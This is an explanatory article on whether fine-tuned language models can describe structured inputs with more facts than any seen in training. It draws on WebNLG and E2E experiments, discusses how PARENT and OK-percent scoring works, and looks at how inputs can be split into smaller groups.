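# Length generalisation in language models: inputs with more data units than any seen in training

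## Data units, fine-tuning and the question of larger inputs

In machine learning, length generalisation means good performance on inputs larger or longer than any in the training data. The question comes up whenever someone fine-tunes a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a lot of general text and training it further on examples of one task. Users can later submit inputs larger than any of those examples.

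In *SPOR*, Xu and Wang (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, to turn lists of facts into English. No list in the training set had more than three facts. They then gave the model five facts about the astronaut Elliot See: he studied at the University of Texas at Austin, that university belongs to the University of Texas System, he was born in Dallas, he died in St. Louis, and his status is "deceased". The output covered his studies, birthplace and death, but left out his status and the university's affiliation. Whether the status counts as missing is arguable, since readers can infer it from his death, but the affiliation is clearly missing.

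Xu, Titov and Lapata (2023) report a worse failure in *Compositional Generalization for Data-to-Text Generation*. They trained T5, a smaller model from Google, on at most two facts at a time. Given five facts about the Spanish dish ajoblanco, it produced one short sentence that dropped three of them and described Spaniards as an ethnic group of Andalusia, where the input had Spain. Xu and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

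### What counts as a larger input

A data unit is one separable item of a structured input. In both cases above it is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Elliot See, birth place, Dallas). Input size is the number of data units in one input. The training threshold, N, is the largest input size in the training set. The Llama model had N = 3 and received an input of size 5. N describes only the fine-tuning data, and the model's earlier general training almost certainly included long runs of facts in ordinary prose.

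Size is easy to confuse with length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model works on. To feed triples to a model, someone has to write them out as a single string, a step that researchers call linearisation. Xu and Wang put a marker before each subject, predicate and object, and join the triples end to end. Here is their example of two facts about the actor Bill Oddie, with capitals standing for the markers:

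HEAD Bananaman RELATION starring TAIL Bill Oddie HEAD Bill Oddie RELATION birth place TAIL Lancashire

The input size is 2. The string has 15 items (nine words and six markers), and slightly more once a tokeniser splits "Bananaman" into pieces. The human-written text for this input has ten words: "Bill Oddie, who was born in Lancashire, starred in Bananaman." The same content fits in six words, as in "Lancashire-born Bill Oddie starred in Bananaman". Replacing Lancashire with a full postal address would make the string much longer but leave the size at 2. In real data, input size, string length and text length tend to rise together, so a bad result on a large input does not by itself show which of them caused it.

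### The task and its two main datasets

Data-to-text generation is the task of writing fluent text from structured data. In the version studied most for this question, the text should state every fact, or data unit, in the input and nothing else. An omission is a data unit missing from the text, and a hallucination is a statement that the input does not support. The task is convenient for studying input size because data units are easy to count and a reader can usually tell whether the text states each one.

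The WebNLG dataset draws its triples from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes 25,298 pairs of input and text, with 1 to 7 triples per input. About 44% of the pairs have one or two triples and 24% have five to seven. Gardent and colleagues use "data unit" for the whole set of triples, while Xu and Wang use it for a single triple, the sense needed for counting. In *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020) released a corrected and extended version with 13,211 training inputs and 35,426 texts in 16 categories. Xu and Wang used this version and found that inputs with six or seven triples come from only four categories: astronauts, monuments, universities and companies. Comparing small and large inputs across the whole dataset therefore partly means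 comparing topics.

The E2E dataset covers only restaurants. For *The E2E Dataset*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) showed crowd workers pictures that encoded a restaurant's attributes and collected about 50,000 descriptions. One example of an input is name[The Phoenix], eatType[pub], food[French]. Novikova and colleagues count the name as an attribute and report 3 to 8 attributes per input. Xu and Wang use a later version and exclude the name, counting 1 to 7 attribute-value pairs as the data units. Their version has 45 distinct pairs, compared with 3,873 distinct triples in their WebNLG data, so an E2E input of size 7 contains nearly as much as the format can express.

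The original E2E texts are also noisy. Workers could skip attributes that seemed unimportant, and when Novikova and colleagues checked 50 pairs, 40% had missing or extra content. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) includes an E2E pair whose input lists only "English" food and a "cheap" price, while the text offers Tuscan beef for £10.50.

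A model trained on texts that omit facts from their inputs can learn to omit facts too. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) kept the human texts and used a pattern-matching script to rewrite each input to match its text. They trained the same plain sequence-to-sequence generator on each version and measured the share of attributes it missed, added or got wrong on the original test set. The error rate was 15.94% with the original training data, nearly all of it omissions, and 0.97% with the cleaned data. So the omission rate of any model trained on the original E2E data mostly reflects mismatches between the training inputs and texts. Dušek and colleagues suggested that input size might also play a part, since the original test inputs averaged 6.91 attributes and the training inputs 5.52, but they did not test this separately.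 Xu and Wang used the cleaned version and filtered it further.

### The models and how researchers fine-tune them

T5 and BART are encoder-decoder models. The encoder uses the whole input to compute a vector for each input token, and the decoder uses those vectors to produce the text one token at a time. GPT-2, Mistral-7b and Llama-2-13b are decoder-only models. They use a single network that treats input and output as one sequence and computes each token from the ones before it. The output comes after the input, so a larger input moves the whole output to later positions. Both kinds of model end the text by producing an end marker, and a model that produces it too early will leave out facts.

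Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. If W is a weight matrix, the tuned model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share an inner dimension r. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its correction with r = 8 has 65,536. Xu and Wang used r = 8 and α = 32 for all six of their models, from BART-large with 406 million parameters up to Llama-2-13b, so the tuning method did not vary with the model. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned T5-large but used LoRA for the newer and larger T5-Gemma2. A difference between the results of those two models could come from size, age or tuning method.

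### How the scores work

BLEU is the oldest of the common scores and does not use the input. It takes the sequences of one to four words in the output, computes for each length the share that also occurs in a human reference text, and combines the shares in a geometric mean. It lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which BLEU scores a false text above an accurate one. The reference describes Michael Dahlquist as the drummer of a Seattle band called Silkworm. A text that put him in the Grateful Dead got a BLEU of 0.79, while an accurate text that gave his birthplace and no band got 0.73.

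Their own score, PARENT, compares the output with both the input data and the reference. It combines a precision P and a recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

In the precision score, a run of words in the output counts as 1 if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise it counts as w, which in the simplest version is the share of its words that occur in the input data. Recall has two components. R_ref is the share of the reference's runs that the output recovers, with each run weighted by its w, so that reference material with no basis in the data hardly counts. R_data is the share of each input value that appears in the output in the right order, averaged over all the values. The two combine as R = R_ref^(1−λ) × R_data^λ. When no human ratings are available for tuning, Dhingra and colleagues set λ for each example to one minus the share of the input that the reference covers.

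If the reference for the Phoenix input above is "The Phoenix is a French pub" and a model outputs "The Phoenix is a pub", the output omits the type of food.

- Precision for runs of one to four words is 1, 0.875, 0.78 and 0.75, because "a pub" and the longer runs that end in it do not occur in the reference and get only partial credit. The geometric mean is P = 0.85.
- Four words in the reference have a basis in the data (The, Phoenix, French, pub) and the output has three of them, which gives 0.75. The figures for longer runs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33. The geometric mean is R_ref = 0.5.
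- Two of the three input values appear in the output, so R_data = 0.67. But the reference covers the whole input, which makes λ = 0, and R_data drops out.

PARENT is then 2 × 0.85 × 0.5 / 1.35 = 0.63. The same arithmetic for two other outputs, with single-sentence BLEU for comparison, gives:

| Output | Facts missing | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Phoenix is a French pub | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
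| The Phoenix is a pub | 1 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| The Phoenix is a pub serving French food | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The last output is complete and correct, but both its scores are worse than those of the output with a fact missing. With λ = 0.5, PARENT would rank the complete output higher, at 0.73 against 0.69. On WebNLG, though, the references usually cover the whole input, so λ is often at or near 0, and an omission lowers PARENT mainly by reducing the match with the reference. Several references help because PARENT takes the best score among them.

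PARENT is still useful. Dhingra and colleagues found that, for whole systems in the WebNLG challenge, its better variant correlated at 0.88 with human ratings of meaning, against 0.78 for BLEU. When choosing between two individual texts from a dataset of biographies, it agreed with people only about 60% of the time. A difference of a point or two in average PARENT may well be real, but it does not measure how many facts are missing. Priyanka and colleagues found that fine-tuned models scored higher than prompted ones on BLEU and PARENT even though the prompted models omitted fewer triples.

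OK-percent is the share of outputs that pass a check for omissions and hallucinations, introduced by Dušek and Kasner (2020) in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*. The check uses an inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. A template first turns each data unit into a plain sentence. The model then tests whether each sentence follows from the output, which detects omissions, and whether the output follows from all the sentences together, which detects hallucinations. In the paper's example, the input describes Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the output is an invitation to bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area. The pub sentence gets an entailment probability of 0.04, so it counts as omitted, and the mention of kids counts as a hallucination. On the Elliot See output, a sound inference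 model would treat "deceased" as implied and flag the missing affiliation. It might also flag the placement of Dallas in Texas, which is true but was not in the input.

The check agreed with a handcrafted script on 93% of E2E outputs and with human ratings on somewhat over 75% of WebNLG outputs. Some of its mistakes are predictable, such as rejecting "cheap" as a rendering of "less than £20". But when Dušek and Kasner went through 100 disagreements on each dataset, they found that the check had been right in nearly half of them. Its errors were almost uncorrelated with the number of triples (−0.05 on WebNLG), which is reassuring for using it on larger inputs, at least up to seven triples.

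OK-percent has a different problem with size, because an output fails if it misses even one fact, however many facts the input had. If a model dropped each fact independently 5% of the time, 90% of its outputs would pass at size 2 and only 70% at size 7, even though it handled each fact equally well. Quality can fall as inputs grow, whatever sizes were in training, and this effect is easy to mistake for a failure of length generalisation. Xu and Wang avoid this mistake by testing models trained with and without large inputs on the same large inputs.

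### Why some inputs will always be larger

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new inputs by recombining known parts according to known rules. One part of it is productivity, the ability to handle inputs larger than any seen in training. For example, a model shows productivity if it was trained on inputs of up to three facts and can describe six. Another part is systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. A model shows systematicity if it can describe a birthplace and an occupation together when its training inputs never contained both.

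Any finite training set has a largest input, and an input with one more data unit falls outside the range seen in training. Collecting bigger examples raises this limit but doesn't remove it, and Xu and colleagues point out that bigger examples take annotators more time and effort. A training set also can't include every possible input of the sizes it covers. The 3,873 triples in Xu and Wang's WebNLG data can form about 7.5 million different pairs and more than 10^21 sets of seven. Most of those sets would make no sense as the subject of one text, but even the sensible ones far outnumber what anyone could annotate.

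## Fine-tuned models compared with and without large inputs in training

Xu and Wang fine-tuned each of their models twice, once on a training set with no inputs above the threshold N and once on a set with some, to measure how much worse a model performs without large inputs in training. Both versions then described the same test inputs, all above N. Both perform worse on larger inputs (the size effect), so the difference between their scores, called the gap, mostly reflects what the large training inputs contributed.

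### How Xu and Wang built the training and test sets

Xu and Wang call the training set without large inputs Invisible and the one with them Visible. They gave both sets the same total number of data units, because a model trained on Visible might otherwise score better just from having more training data. One input with six facts counts as much as three inputs with two facts each.

With N = 3 on WebNLG, the Invisible and Visible sets each contain 1,352 data units. The Invisible set has 681 samples (a sample is one input with its human-written text or texts), with an average of 2.0 data units per input. The Visible set has 274 samples, with an average of 4.9. Both sets are small compared with the full WebNLG training data.

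The two sets also had to contain roughly the same facts in the same proportions, which Xu and Wang checked with the Chernoff divergence. Let p_k be the share of data unit k among all the data units in one set, and q_k its share in the other. The divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

where the sum runs over all data units and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. D is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the sets have no data unit in common. Xu and Wang allowed at most 0.02. To give a sense of how strict that is, take α = 1/2. D then reaches 0.02 if half of the facts are 39% more common in one set than in the other, and the other half are 39% less common. So the sets match well overall, but single facts can still differ noticeably in frequency.

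Every data unit in the test inputs also occurs in both training sets. This rules out the simplest explanation for an omission, that the model never learned to put that fact into words. For example, Llama-2-13b left out the affiliation of Elliot See's university, even though it had already seen that triple in a smaller input.

For each N, the test set contains every input in the original test data with more than N data units. On WebNLG, Xu and Wang kept only the four categories that have inputs of six or seven triples, to hold the topics constant. That left 219 test inputs for N = 3, 153 for N = 4 and 99 for N = 5. The E2E test sets are larger, with 1,314, 1,002 and 477 inputs for the same values of N. Each test set contains the next one, so subtraction shows that the 219 WebNLG inputs include 66 with four triples, 54 with five and 99 with six or seven.

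The two training sets have the same total number of data units, but they differ in more than input size. An input with n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of facts. With no input above size 3, the 1,352 data units in the Invisible set can form at most 1,352 pairs. The Visible set, with 4.9 facts per input, must have at least 2,650. The Visible-trained model therefore got at least about twice as much practice at combining facts, and it may have seen more of the particular pairs that come up in the test. Part of the gap could therefore come from unfamiliar combinations, which Xu and Wang study in a separate test of systematicity. However, the Invisible set has 2.5 times as many inputs to learn from, each with a complete text, which could narrow the gap.

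### The models and their training

Xu and Wang used LoRA for all six models: BART-large (406 million parameters), T5-large (738 million), GPT-2-large (774 million), Mistral-7b, T5-11b and Llama-2-13b.

LoRA itself might affect how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *LoRA* (2021) compares it with full fine-tuning for GPT-2-large on WebNLG. On topics that occurred in training, full fine-tuning got a BLEU score of 65.3 and LoRA got 64.0. On new topics, LoRA did better, scoring 48.4 to full fine-tuning's 43.1. If the same held for input size, full fine-tuning would produce larger gaps than the ones Xu and Wang found. This is only a guess, because a new topic and a larger input are different kinds of change.

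More importantly, for this test Xu and Wang reported each model's best-scoring checkpoint (a copy saved during fine-tuning), as judged on the test set itself. This raises both scores and could widen or narrow the gap between them. In practice, choosing a checkpoint by its performance on large inputs requires setting some aside, which someone with only small inputs could not do. The Invisible scores are therefore best cases, and having no large inputs may lower performance in practice by more than the measured gaps.

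### The gaps at each threshold

The table gives the gap in PARENT points, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the six models. The last two columns show how the test and training sets changed with N.

| Dataset | N | Mean gap | Test inputs | Test inputs of size 6 or 7 | Visible samples above N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 3 | 1.4 | 219 | 45% | 83% |
| WebNLG | 4 | 1.7 | 153 | 65% | 83% |
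| WebNLG | 5 | 0.5 | 99 | 100% | 54% |
| E2E | 3 | 1.8 | 1,314 | 36% | 49% |
| E2E | 4 | 0.6 | 1,002 | 48% | 18% |
| E2E | 5 | 0.3 | 477 | 100% | 6% |

All six models had gaps on both datasets. On E2E, the gap shrank in every model each time N increased. On WebNLG, it widened from N = 3 to N = 4 in four of the six models, and the average gap fell only at N = 5.

Xu and Wang write that most models have more significant gaps at smaller thresholds. This is accurate for E2E. On WebNLG, it holds for N = 5 against the two lower thresholds, but most models had a larger gap at N = 4 than at N = 3.

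At N = 3, the gap of one or two points between training with and without large inputs is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six models when input size isn't limited. Xu and Wang also trained all six on the full datasets, and the best and worst PARENT scores on the ordinary test sets then differed by 1.7 points on WebNLG and 1.4 on E2E, even though the largest model has over 30 times as many parameters as the smallest.

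Some of the individual gaps are probably too small to distinguish from chance. If the scores of the two outputs for the same input typically differ by about 10 points in either direction, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.7 points for 219 inputs, 1.0 for 99 inputs and 0.3 for 1,314 inputs. On that assumption, the average E2E gap at N = 3 is much larger than chance would explain, but the WebNLG gaps at N = 5 could easily be due to chance for any single model. The models' agreement on the direction strengthens the evidence, but they all used the same training and test inputs, so the six models provide less evidence than six independent experiments would.

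### What the errors look like

Xu and Wang print three pairs of outputs from Llama-2-13b, all with N = 3. In the pair about Elliot See, the Visible-trained version gave his places of birth and death in one sentence and his university and its affiliation in another. The Invisible-trained version left out the affiliation. Both left out his status, "deceased". The PARENT score was 82.85 for the Visible-trained version's output and 70.91 for the Invisible-trained version's.

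The missing fact, the university's affiliation, is the only one of the five that is about the university. The other four are about See himself, so a writer can join them with "and". The affiliation needs a clause attached to the university, and the Visible-trained version produced one with "which is affiliated to". The omission may therefore have as much to do with sentence structure as with the number of facts.

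The shorter output states three facts outright, which is also the largest number in any of the model's training inputs. The second example suggests that the model had not learned to stop after three. Its input describes a coffee shop called Browns Cambridge with seven attribute-value pairs, not counting the name, and the Invisible-trained version stated six of them. It left out the riverside area. The input oddly gives two areas for one coffee shop, the city centre and the riverside, and even the Visible-trained version mentioned the second only in an extra sentence at the end. The scores were 62.84 and 53.84.

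The third example is a hallucination. The input describes Clowns, a coffee shop near Clare Hall with English food and a rating of 5 out of 5. The input has four pairs, only one more than the threshold. The Visible-trained version described it correctly. The Invisible-trained version included all four facts but also placed the food "in the higher price range", although the input has no price.

Xu and Wang attribute errors like these to the difficulty of handling more data units. The error for Clowns has another plausible explanation. Both Invisible-trained E2E outputs begin with the name followed by "is a coffee shop providing" and a type of food. If many training texts continued this opening with a price range, the model may have completed a familiar pattern. A pattern of venue type, food and price has three pairs, so it fits within the threshold. The error would then come from the learned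 pattern as well as the input size, and a single example can't show which mattered more.

The scores for Clowns were 64.59 and 23.47. The false phrase cannot account for most of that 41-point difference. An added phrase does not lower recall, and this one makes up 5 of the output's 26 words. Removing it would raise precision by roughly a quarter and the score from 23 to about 30. The rest of the difference must come from wording that matches the human-written texts less closely.

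### How well PARENT tracks missing facts

In the first two examples, the outputs missing one fact scored 12 and 9 points lower. If each omission lowered the score by about 10 points and nothing else affected it, a mean gap of 1.4 points would correspond to one extra omission in about seven outputs, which would be serious for anyone who needs complete texts. But the Clowns scores show that other things affect the score too, and another experiment by Xu and Wang shows how much.

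In that experiment, they trained the models on the full datasets, with no limit on input size. For each test input with at least two data units, they shuffled the units into two random orders and generated a text from each. A search algorithm checked whether each text contained exactly the facts in the input. On E2E, T5-11b got the facts right in 99% of its outputs and GPT-2-large in 84%. Their PARENT scores on the ordinary test set were nearly identical, at 62.56 and 62.60. Accuracy and PARENT were measured on somewhat different inputs, but the PARENT scores still did not reflect the large difference in accuracy.

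Xu and Wang retrained the models after rearranging each training input so that its facts followed the order of the human-written text. The retrained models tended to follow the order of the input, even when that order was arbitrary. For T5-large on E2E, the texts became more complete but less like the references. The share of test inputs with correct facts under both orders rose from 91% to 98%, while PARENT fell from 63.1 to 55.7.

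A PARENT gap of one or two points could mean more missing facts, a different order, or less natural phrasing. It could also mask a larger difference in missing facts. The gaps show that training on large inputs made the outputs more like good human descriptions of large inputs. To find out how many facts the model trained without large inputs left out, researchers would need to count omissions and hallucinations directly for both training sets.

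### What model size and architecture explain

Xu and Wang conclude that the larger models are better at productivity overall. They base this mainly on the scores after Invisible training and treat the Visible score as an upper bound. The Invisible scores support their conclusion. On WebNLG, T5-11b had the best Invisible score at every threshold, and on E2E the best was always one of the three largest models. But a larger model can write better descriptions after either kind of training and still benefit just as much from seeing large inputs, so a high Invisible score does not imply a small gap between the Visible and Invisible scores.

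GPT-2-large had by far the largest gap, at 5.08 points on E2E with N = 3. Without it, the average for that threshold drops from 1.8 to about 1.1. The number of parameters can't be the reason, since T5-large has almost as many. GPT-2-large is a decoder-only model, but so are Mistral-7b and Llama-2-13b, which are among the five models that averaged about 1.1. A decoder-only model may need to be large, or to have better pretraining, to handle inputs of a new size. The test included only one small decoder-only model and one large encoder-decoder model, so these explanations can't be separated.

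GPT-2-large also had trouble when it trained on inputs of every size. It scored 84% on the E2E fact check, compared with 95% for T5-large and at least 98% for the other four models. Its problem is therefore not limited to input sizes missing from training. A model that is generally less reliable at including every fact may depend more on training examples that resemble the test inputs.

Larger models do not necessarily make fewer factual errors. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, compared twelve fine-tuned models from the T5, BART, OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 families on five datasets, including WebNLG and E2E. The larger models wrote more readable and informative texts but were sometimes less faithful to the data. The study used ordinary fine-tuning and did not test input sizes unseen in training, so its results concern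 the general effect of model size, not the gap between models trained with and without large inputs.

T5-11b was at the opposite extreme from GPT-2-large, with WebNLG gaps of 0.12 to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The other five models averaged about 1.6 points at N = 3, 2.0 at N = 4 and 0.6 at N = 5. A large encoder-decoder model may be able to describe more facts at once than it saw in training, or T5-11b may have seen large WebNLG inputs before Xu and Wang fine-tuned it.

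Two families of T5 models have an 11-billion-parameter version. The original T5 had some supervised training on translation, summarisation, classification and question answering, but *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020) notes that none of these tasks involved writing text from structured data. The later Flan-T5 models were trained further on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues assembled the first version of that collection from 62 datasets, including WebNLG and E2E. Longpre, Hou and colleagues report in *The Flan Collection* (2023) that the expanded collection used for Flan-T5 includes all 62. They also found that Flan-T5 needs less fine-tuning than T5 to do well on a single new task, which would be an advantage with only a few hundred training samples.

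Xu and Wang cite the Flan-T5 paper for T5-11b but don't say which version they downloaded. If it was Flan-T5, it had probably already been trained on WebNLG inputs with up to seven triples, so N = 3 was not its real threshold. That would explain its tiny WebNLG gap without any ability to generalise to larger inputs. The explanation is incomplete, because T5-11b did have a gap on E2E, which is also in the Flan collection. Still, the only model whose WebNLG gap is close to zero throughout is the one whose earlier training is in doubt, so it would be unwise to base any claim about large models on it.

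The same problem can affect any pretrained model to some degree. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call it combination leakage. A researcher can keep certain combinations out of the fine-tuning data, but they may have appeared in the pretraining data. They think this casts doubt on all tests that divide a dataset into seen and unseen combinations. The paper's first and third authors wrote the 2024 paper. WebNLG is especially prone to leakage because its facts come ultimately from Wikipedia. A model pretrained on the article on Elliot See has already seen these facts together in prose. If leakage does help with large inputs, it should help the Invisible-trained version most, so never having seen large inputs would lower performance by more than the measured gap.

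### Whether a lower threshold widens the gap

Xu and Wang infer from the larger gaps at small N that models are worse at productivity when the largest input they have seen is smaller. This is plausible and would be useful to know when deciding how large training examples should be, but several other things changed along with N.

The make-up of the Visible set matters most. As N rises, fewer training inputs exceed it, and on E2E the share of Visible samples above the threshold fell from 49% to 18% to 6%. At 6%, the Visible and Invisible sets are so similar that training on either should give similar scores, even for a model that is very poor at handling unseen sizes. If the share were zero, the gap in scores would also be zero apart from noise, however well or badly the model generalised.

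WebNLG offers a partial check, because the share of large samples in its Visible set stayed at 83% from N = 3 to N = 4, while the gap grew slightly, from 1.4 to 1.7. At N = 5, the share dropped to 54% and the gap fell to 0.5. Across the two datasets, the gap follows the share at least as closely as it follows the threshold. Dividing the E2E gaps by the share gives about 3.7, 3.3 and 5.0 for the three thresholds. These values show no decline, so the threshold need not explain much of the E2E trend. This correction is crude, because the first few large examples probably help more than later ones, and the gap at N = 5 is so small that rounding and noise matter a lot.

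The share also affects what the gaps mean in practice. On WebNLG at N = 3, the comparison is between training only on small inputs and training mostly on large ones. On E2E at N = 5, it is between training only on inputs of up to five facts and adding a small number of larger ones. Someone deciding whether to write a handful of large examples is closer to the E2E case, where the measured benefit was 0.3 points. The test doesn't show whether the benefit was small because a handful of examples does little or because a model that has seen five facts at a time hardly needs help with six or seven.

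The test inputs also changed between thresholds. With N = 3, 45% of the WebNLG test inputs were three or four data units above the threshold, while with N = 5 none was more than two above it. Generalising from three facts to seven may be harder than from five to seven, and this would be a real effect of the threshold. But the average score at N = 3 also includes inputs of size 4, only one unit above the threshold, and the average at N = 5 does not. The amount of training data also changed between thresholds.

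The changes in the test inputs would be easy to remove by scoring only the inputs of size 6 or 7 at every threshold, since all three test sets include them (99 on WebNLG and 477 on E2E). Keeping the share of large samples in the Visible set constant would take new training runs. Xu and Wang have released their datasets and the code for building the sets, training and evaluation, so other researchers could do both.

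The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for how it depends on N. On E2E at N = 3, the test set is large and the average gap is clear even without GPT-2-large. On WebNLG, the gaps at N = 3 and N = 4 are of similar size but are based on fewer test inputs. The effect of higher thresholds is uncertain because the Visible sets that should reveal a gap contain fewer large inputs. No input has more than seven data units, so the furthest any model had to generalise was from three to seven. The test therefore doesn't show how models would handle 20 data units, or how a model trained only on inputs with one or two would perform.

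### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Invisible and Visible comparison, with the same models or newer ones. The largest model in it has 13 billion parameters, which Xu and Wang name as a limitation and attribute to the cost of fine-tuning. They suggest testing larger models in a similar way, with a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

Their later work went in that direction but no longer tested productivity. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) studied semantic parsing in *MC2*, the task of turning a sentence into a formal expression such as a database query, and gave the models examples in the prompt. The 2026 paper on combination leakage doesn't divide the data into training and test sets. It gives a model all 16 cases of a small puzzle, in which each letter of a four-letter string determines part of a grid, and asks for a program that reproduces them. A short,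 correct program is evidence that the model has found the rule. But every string has four letters, so the method in this form can't show whether a model would handle a longer one.

Priyanka and colleagues report the most recent WebNLG results by input size, and their comparison includes two fine-tuned models. They give errors for each number of triples but include no second version of each model trained only on small inputs. Their figures therefore show how errors change with input size, but not how much difference it makes to include large inputs in training.

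## Training only on small inputs, and splitting large ones at test time

The lowest threshold Xu and Wang tested was three facts. Xu and colleagues tested thresholds down to two and also scored the outputs with OK-percent, the share of outputs with no omissions or hallucinations. OK-percent measures missing facts more directly than PARENT does.

### What happens at a threshold of two

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on parts of the 2017 WebNLG training set. Each part, named CGFULL-k, contains every example with at most k triples. They used k = 2, 3, 4 and 7, and CGFULL-7 is the whole training set.

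A second series, CGONESHOT-k, keeps one random example for each combination of predicates. If many texts give the birthplace and occupation of different astronauts, it keeps only one of those texts.

The test set is the same for every k and includes inputs of all sizes from 1 to 7. Its "seen" part covers nine topics that also occur in training. Its "unseen" part covers five new topics, with new predicates and new entities. T5 scored as follows after training on CGFULL-k:

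| k | Training examples | OK-percent, seen | BLEU, seen | PARENT, seen | OK-percent, unseen | BLEU, unseen | PARENT, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,712 | 43.87 | 52.54 | 54.31 | 43.43 | 40.83 | 42.92 |
| 3 | 11,350 | 68.07 | 58.70 | 60.26 | 56.90 | 47.14 | 49.46 |
| 4 | 14,744 | 76.52 | 62.63 | 61.67 | 68.07 | 48.64 | 49.60 |
| 7 | 18,101 | 78.27 | 65.01 | 62.17 | 67.68 | 50.01 | 51.75 |

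These are the full results from the paper's appendix. A summary table in the main text gives different scores for unseen topics at k = 2 and k = 7, but those are the CGONESHOT scores for seen topics, apparently copied by mistake.

On seen topics, raising the threshold from two to three increased OK-percent by 24 points. Raising it from three to four added another 8 points, and all the larger examples together added less than 2. On unseen topics, a threshold of four was as good as no threshold.

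The model did worse on large inputs than the score of 43.87 suggests, because the test set also has small ones. About 43% of the training examples have one or two triples. Xu and colleagues don't report scores by input size. If the seen test inputs have the same mix of sizes and 90% of the outputs for small inputs pass, then only about 10% of the outputs for larger inputs pass at k = 2, compared with about 70% at k = 7.

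Fewer test inputs exceed a higher threshold, so the average score would rise with k even if the model always did equally badly above it. Under the same assumption, dividing each shortfall from the k = 7 score by the share of inputs above the threshold roughly corrects for this. The shortfall per input above the threshold is then about 60 points at k = 2, 27 at k = 3 and 9 at k = 4. It still shrinks as k rises, although the amount of training data also grew with k.

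Xu and colleagues print six randomly chosen outputs for inputs with at least five triples, all from models trained with k = 2. Each of T5's six texts contains only two or three of the facts. For Agra Airport, T5's text included the operator and runway length but omitted the country, elevation and airport code, so the hand-picked text about ajoblanco was fairly typical.

Nearly all these texts are single sentences. Over the whole seen test set, T5 averaged 1.07 sentences per text after training with k = 2 and 1.38 with k = 7, compared with 1.37 in the human texts. The model may leave out facts because it has learned to write one short sentence. Later experiments on stopping and output length test this explanation more directly.

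### Fewer examples, but of every size

Training on the 7,712 small examples in CGFULL-2 gave an OK-percent of 43.87 on seen topics. Training on the 2,203 examples in CGONESHOT-7, which come in every size, gave 78.37. This is as good as the result from the whole training set, which is eight times larger than CGONESHOT-7.

The amount of data can't explain the difference. The sizes of the one-shot sets imply that CGONESHOT-7 contains about 8,000 triples. CGFULL-2 contains between 7,712 and 15,424, so it probably has more.

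PARENT differed by only 1.8 points, at 54.31 for the small examples and 56.12 for the mixed ones, while OK-percent differed by 34.5. The gaps that Xu and Wang found at N = 3 were about as small and could also hide many missing facts, but they may not, because Xu and Wang mostly used much larger models and a higher threshold. PARENT can also change when completeness does not. It rose by 6 points from CGONESHOT-7 to CGFULL-7, while OK-percent stayed the same.

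The two training sets differ in more than input size, and this design can't separate the differences:

- CGFULL-2 has only 553 distinct combinations of predicates, each repeated about 14 times on average. CGONESHOT-7 has 2,203. The model may have learned more from the variety than from the size.
- Some predicates may occur only in larger inputs, so a model trained on CGFULL-2 would never have seen them. The matched comparison by Xu and Wang rules this out.
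- Larger inputs come with longer texts, so only one of the two models got much practice at writing several sentences.

The 34.5 points are therefore a good estimate of how much performance this model loses in practice when it is trained on one or two facts at a time, but they probably overestimate the effect of input size alone.

### How the splitting works

If a model can describe two facts but not six, one remedy is to give it the six facts in small groups. Xu and colleagues do this in five steps.

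1. They match each triple in the training data to the sentence in the human text that it resembles most, as measured by BLEU. Triples that match the same sentence form a group.
2. For each pair of predicates in a new input, they compute a weight that estimates how readily the two share a sentence.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the predicates into groups. It starts with one group and adds more until every pair within a group has a weight above a minimum.
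4. The program puts the groups in order. It begins with the group whose predicates most often appear in opening sentences, and then looks each time for the group that has the most names and values in common with the previous one.
5. T5 writes a text for each group, usually one sentence, and the program joins them.

The simplest version takes the weights from counts. For predicates P_i and P_j, the weight is

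γ_ij = #(P_i, P_j) / (#(P_i) + #(P_j))

where the numerator is the number of times the two share a sentence and the denominator adds up how often each occurs, ignoring inputs with a single triple. Two predicates that always occur together get the highest possible weight, 0.5.

For example, an input might give Agra Airport's location, operator and runway length, and these predicates might occur 40, 20 and 30 times in the training data. If location and operator share a sentence 15 times, their weight is 15/(40 + 20) = 0.25. If operator and runway length share a sentence 10 times, their weight is 10/(20 + 30) = 0.20. If location and runway length share a sentence twice, their weight is 2/(40 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

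With a minimum weight of 0.1, the three can't form a single group because the last pair's weight is too low. With two groups, the algorithm separates the runway length, which has the weakest links overall, and keeps the other two together, since their weight of 0.25 is above the minimum. T5 could then write "The Indian Air Force operates Agra Airport in India" for those two and "Agra Airport has a runway length of 1818 metres" for the runway length.

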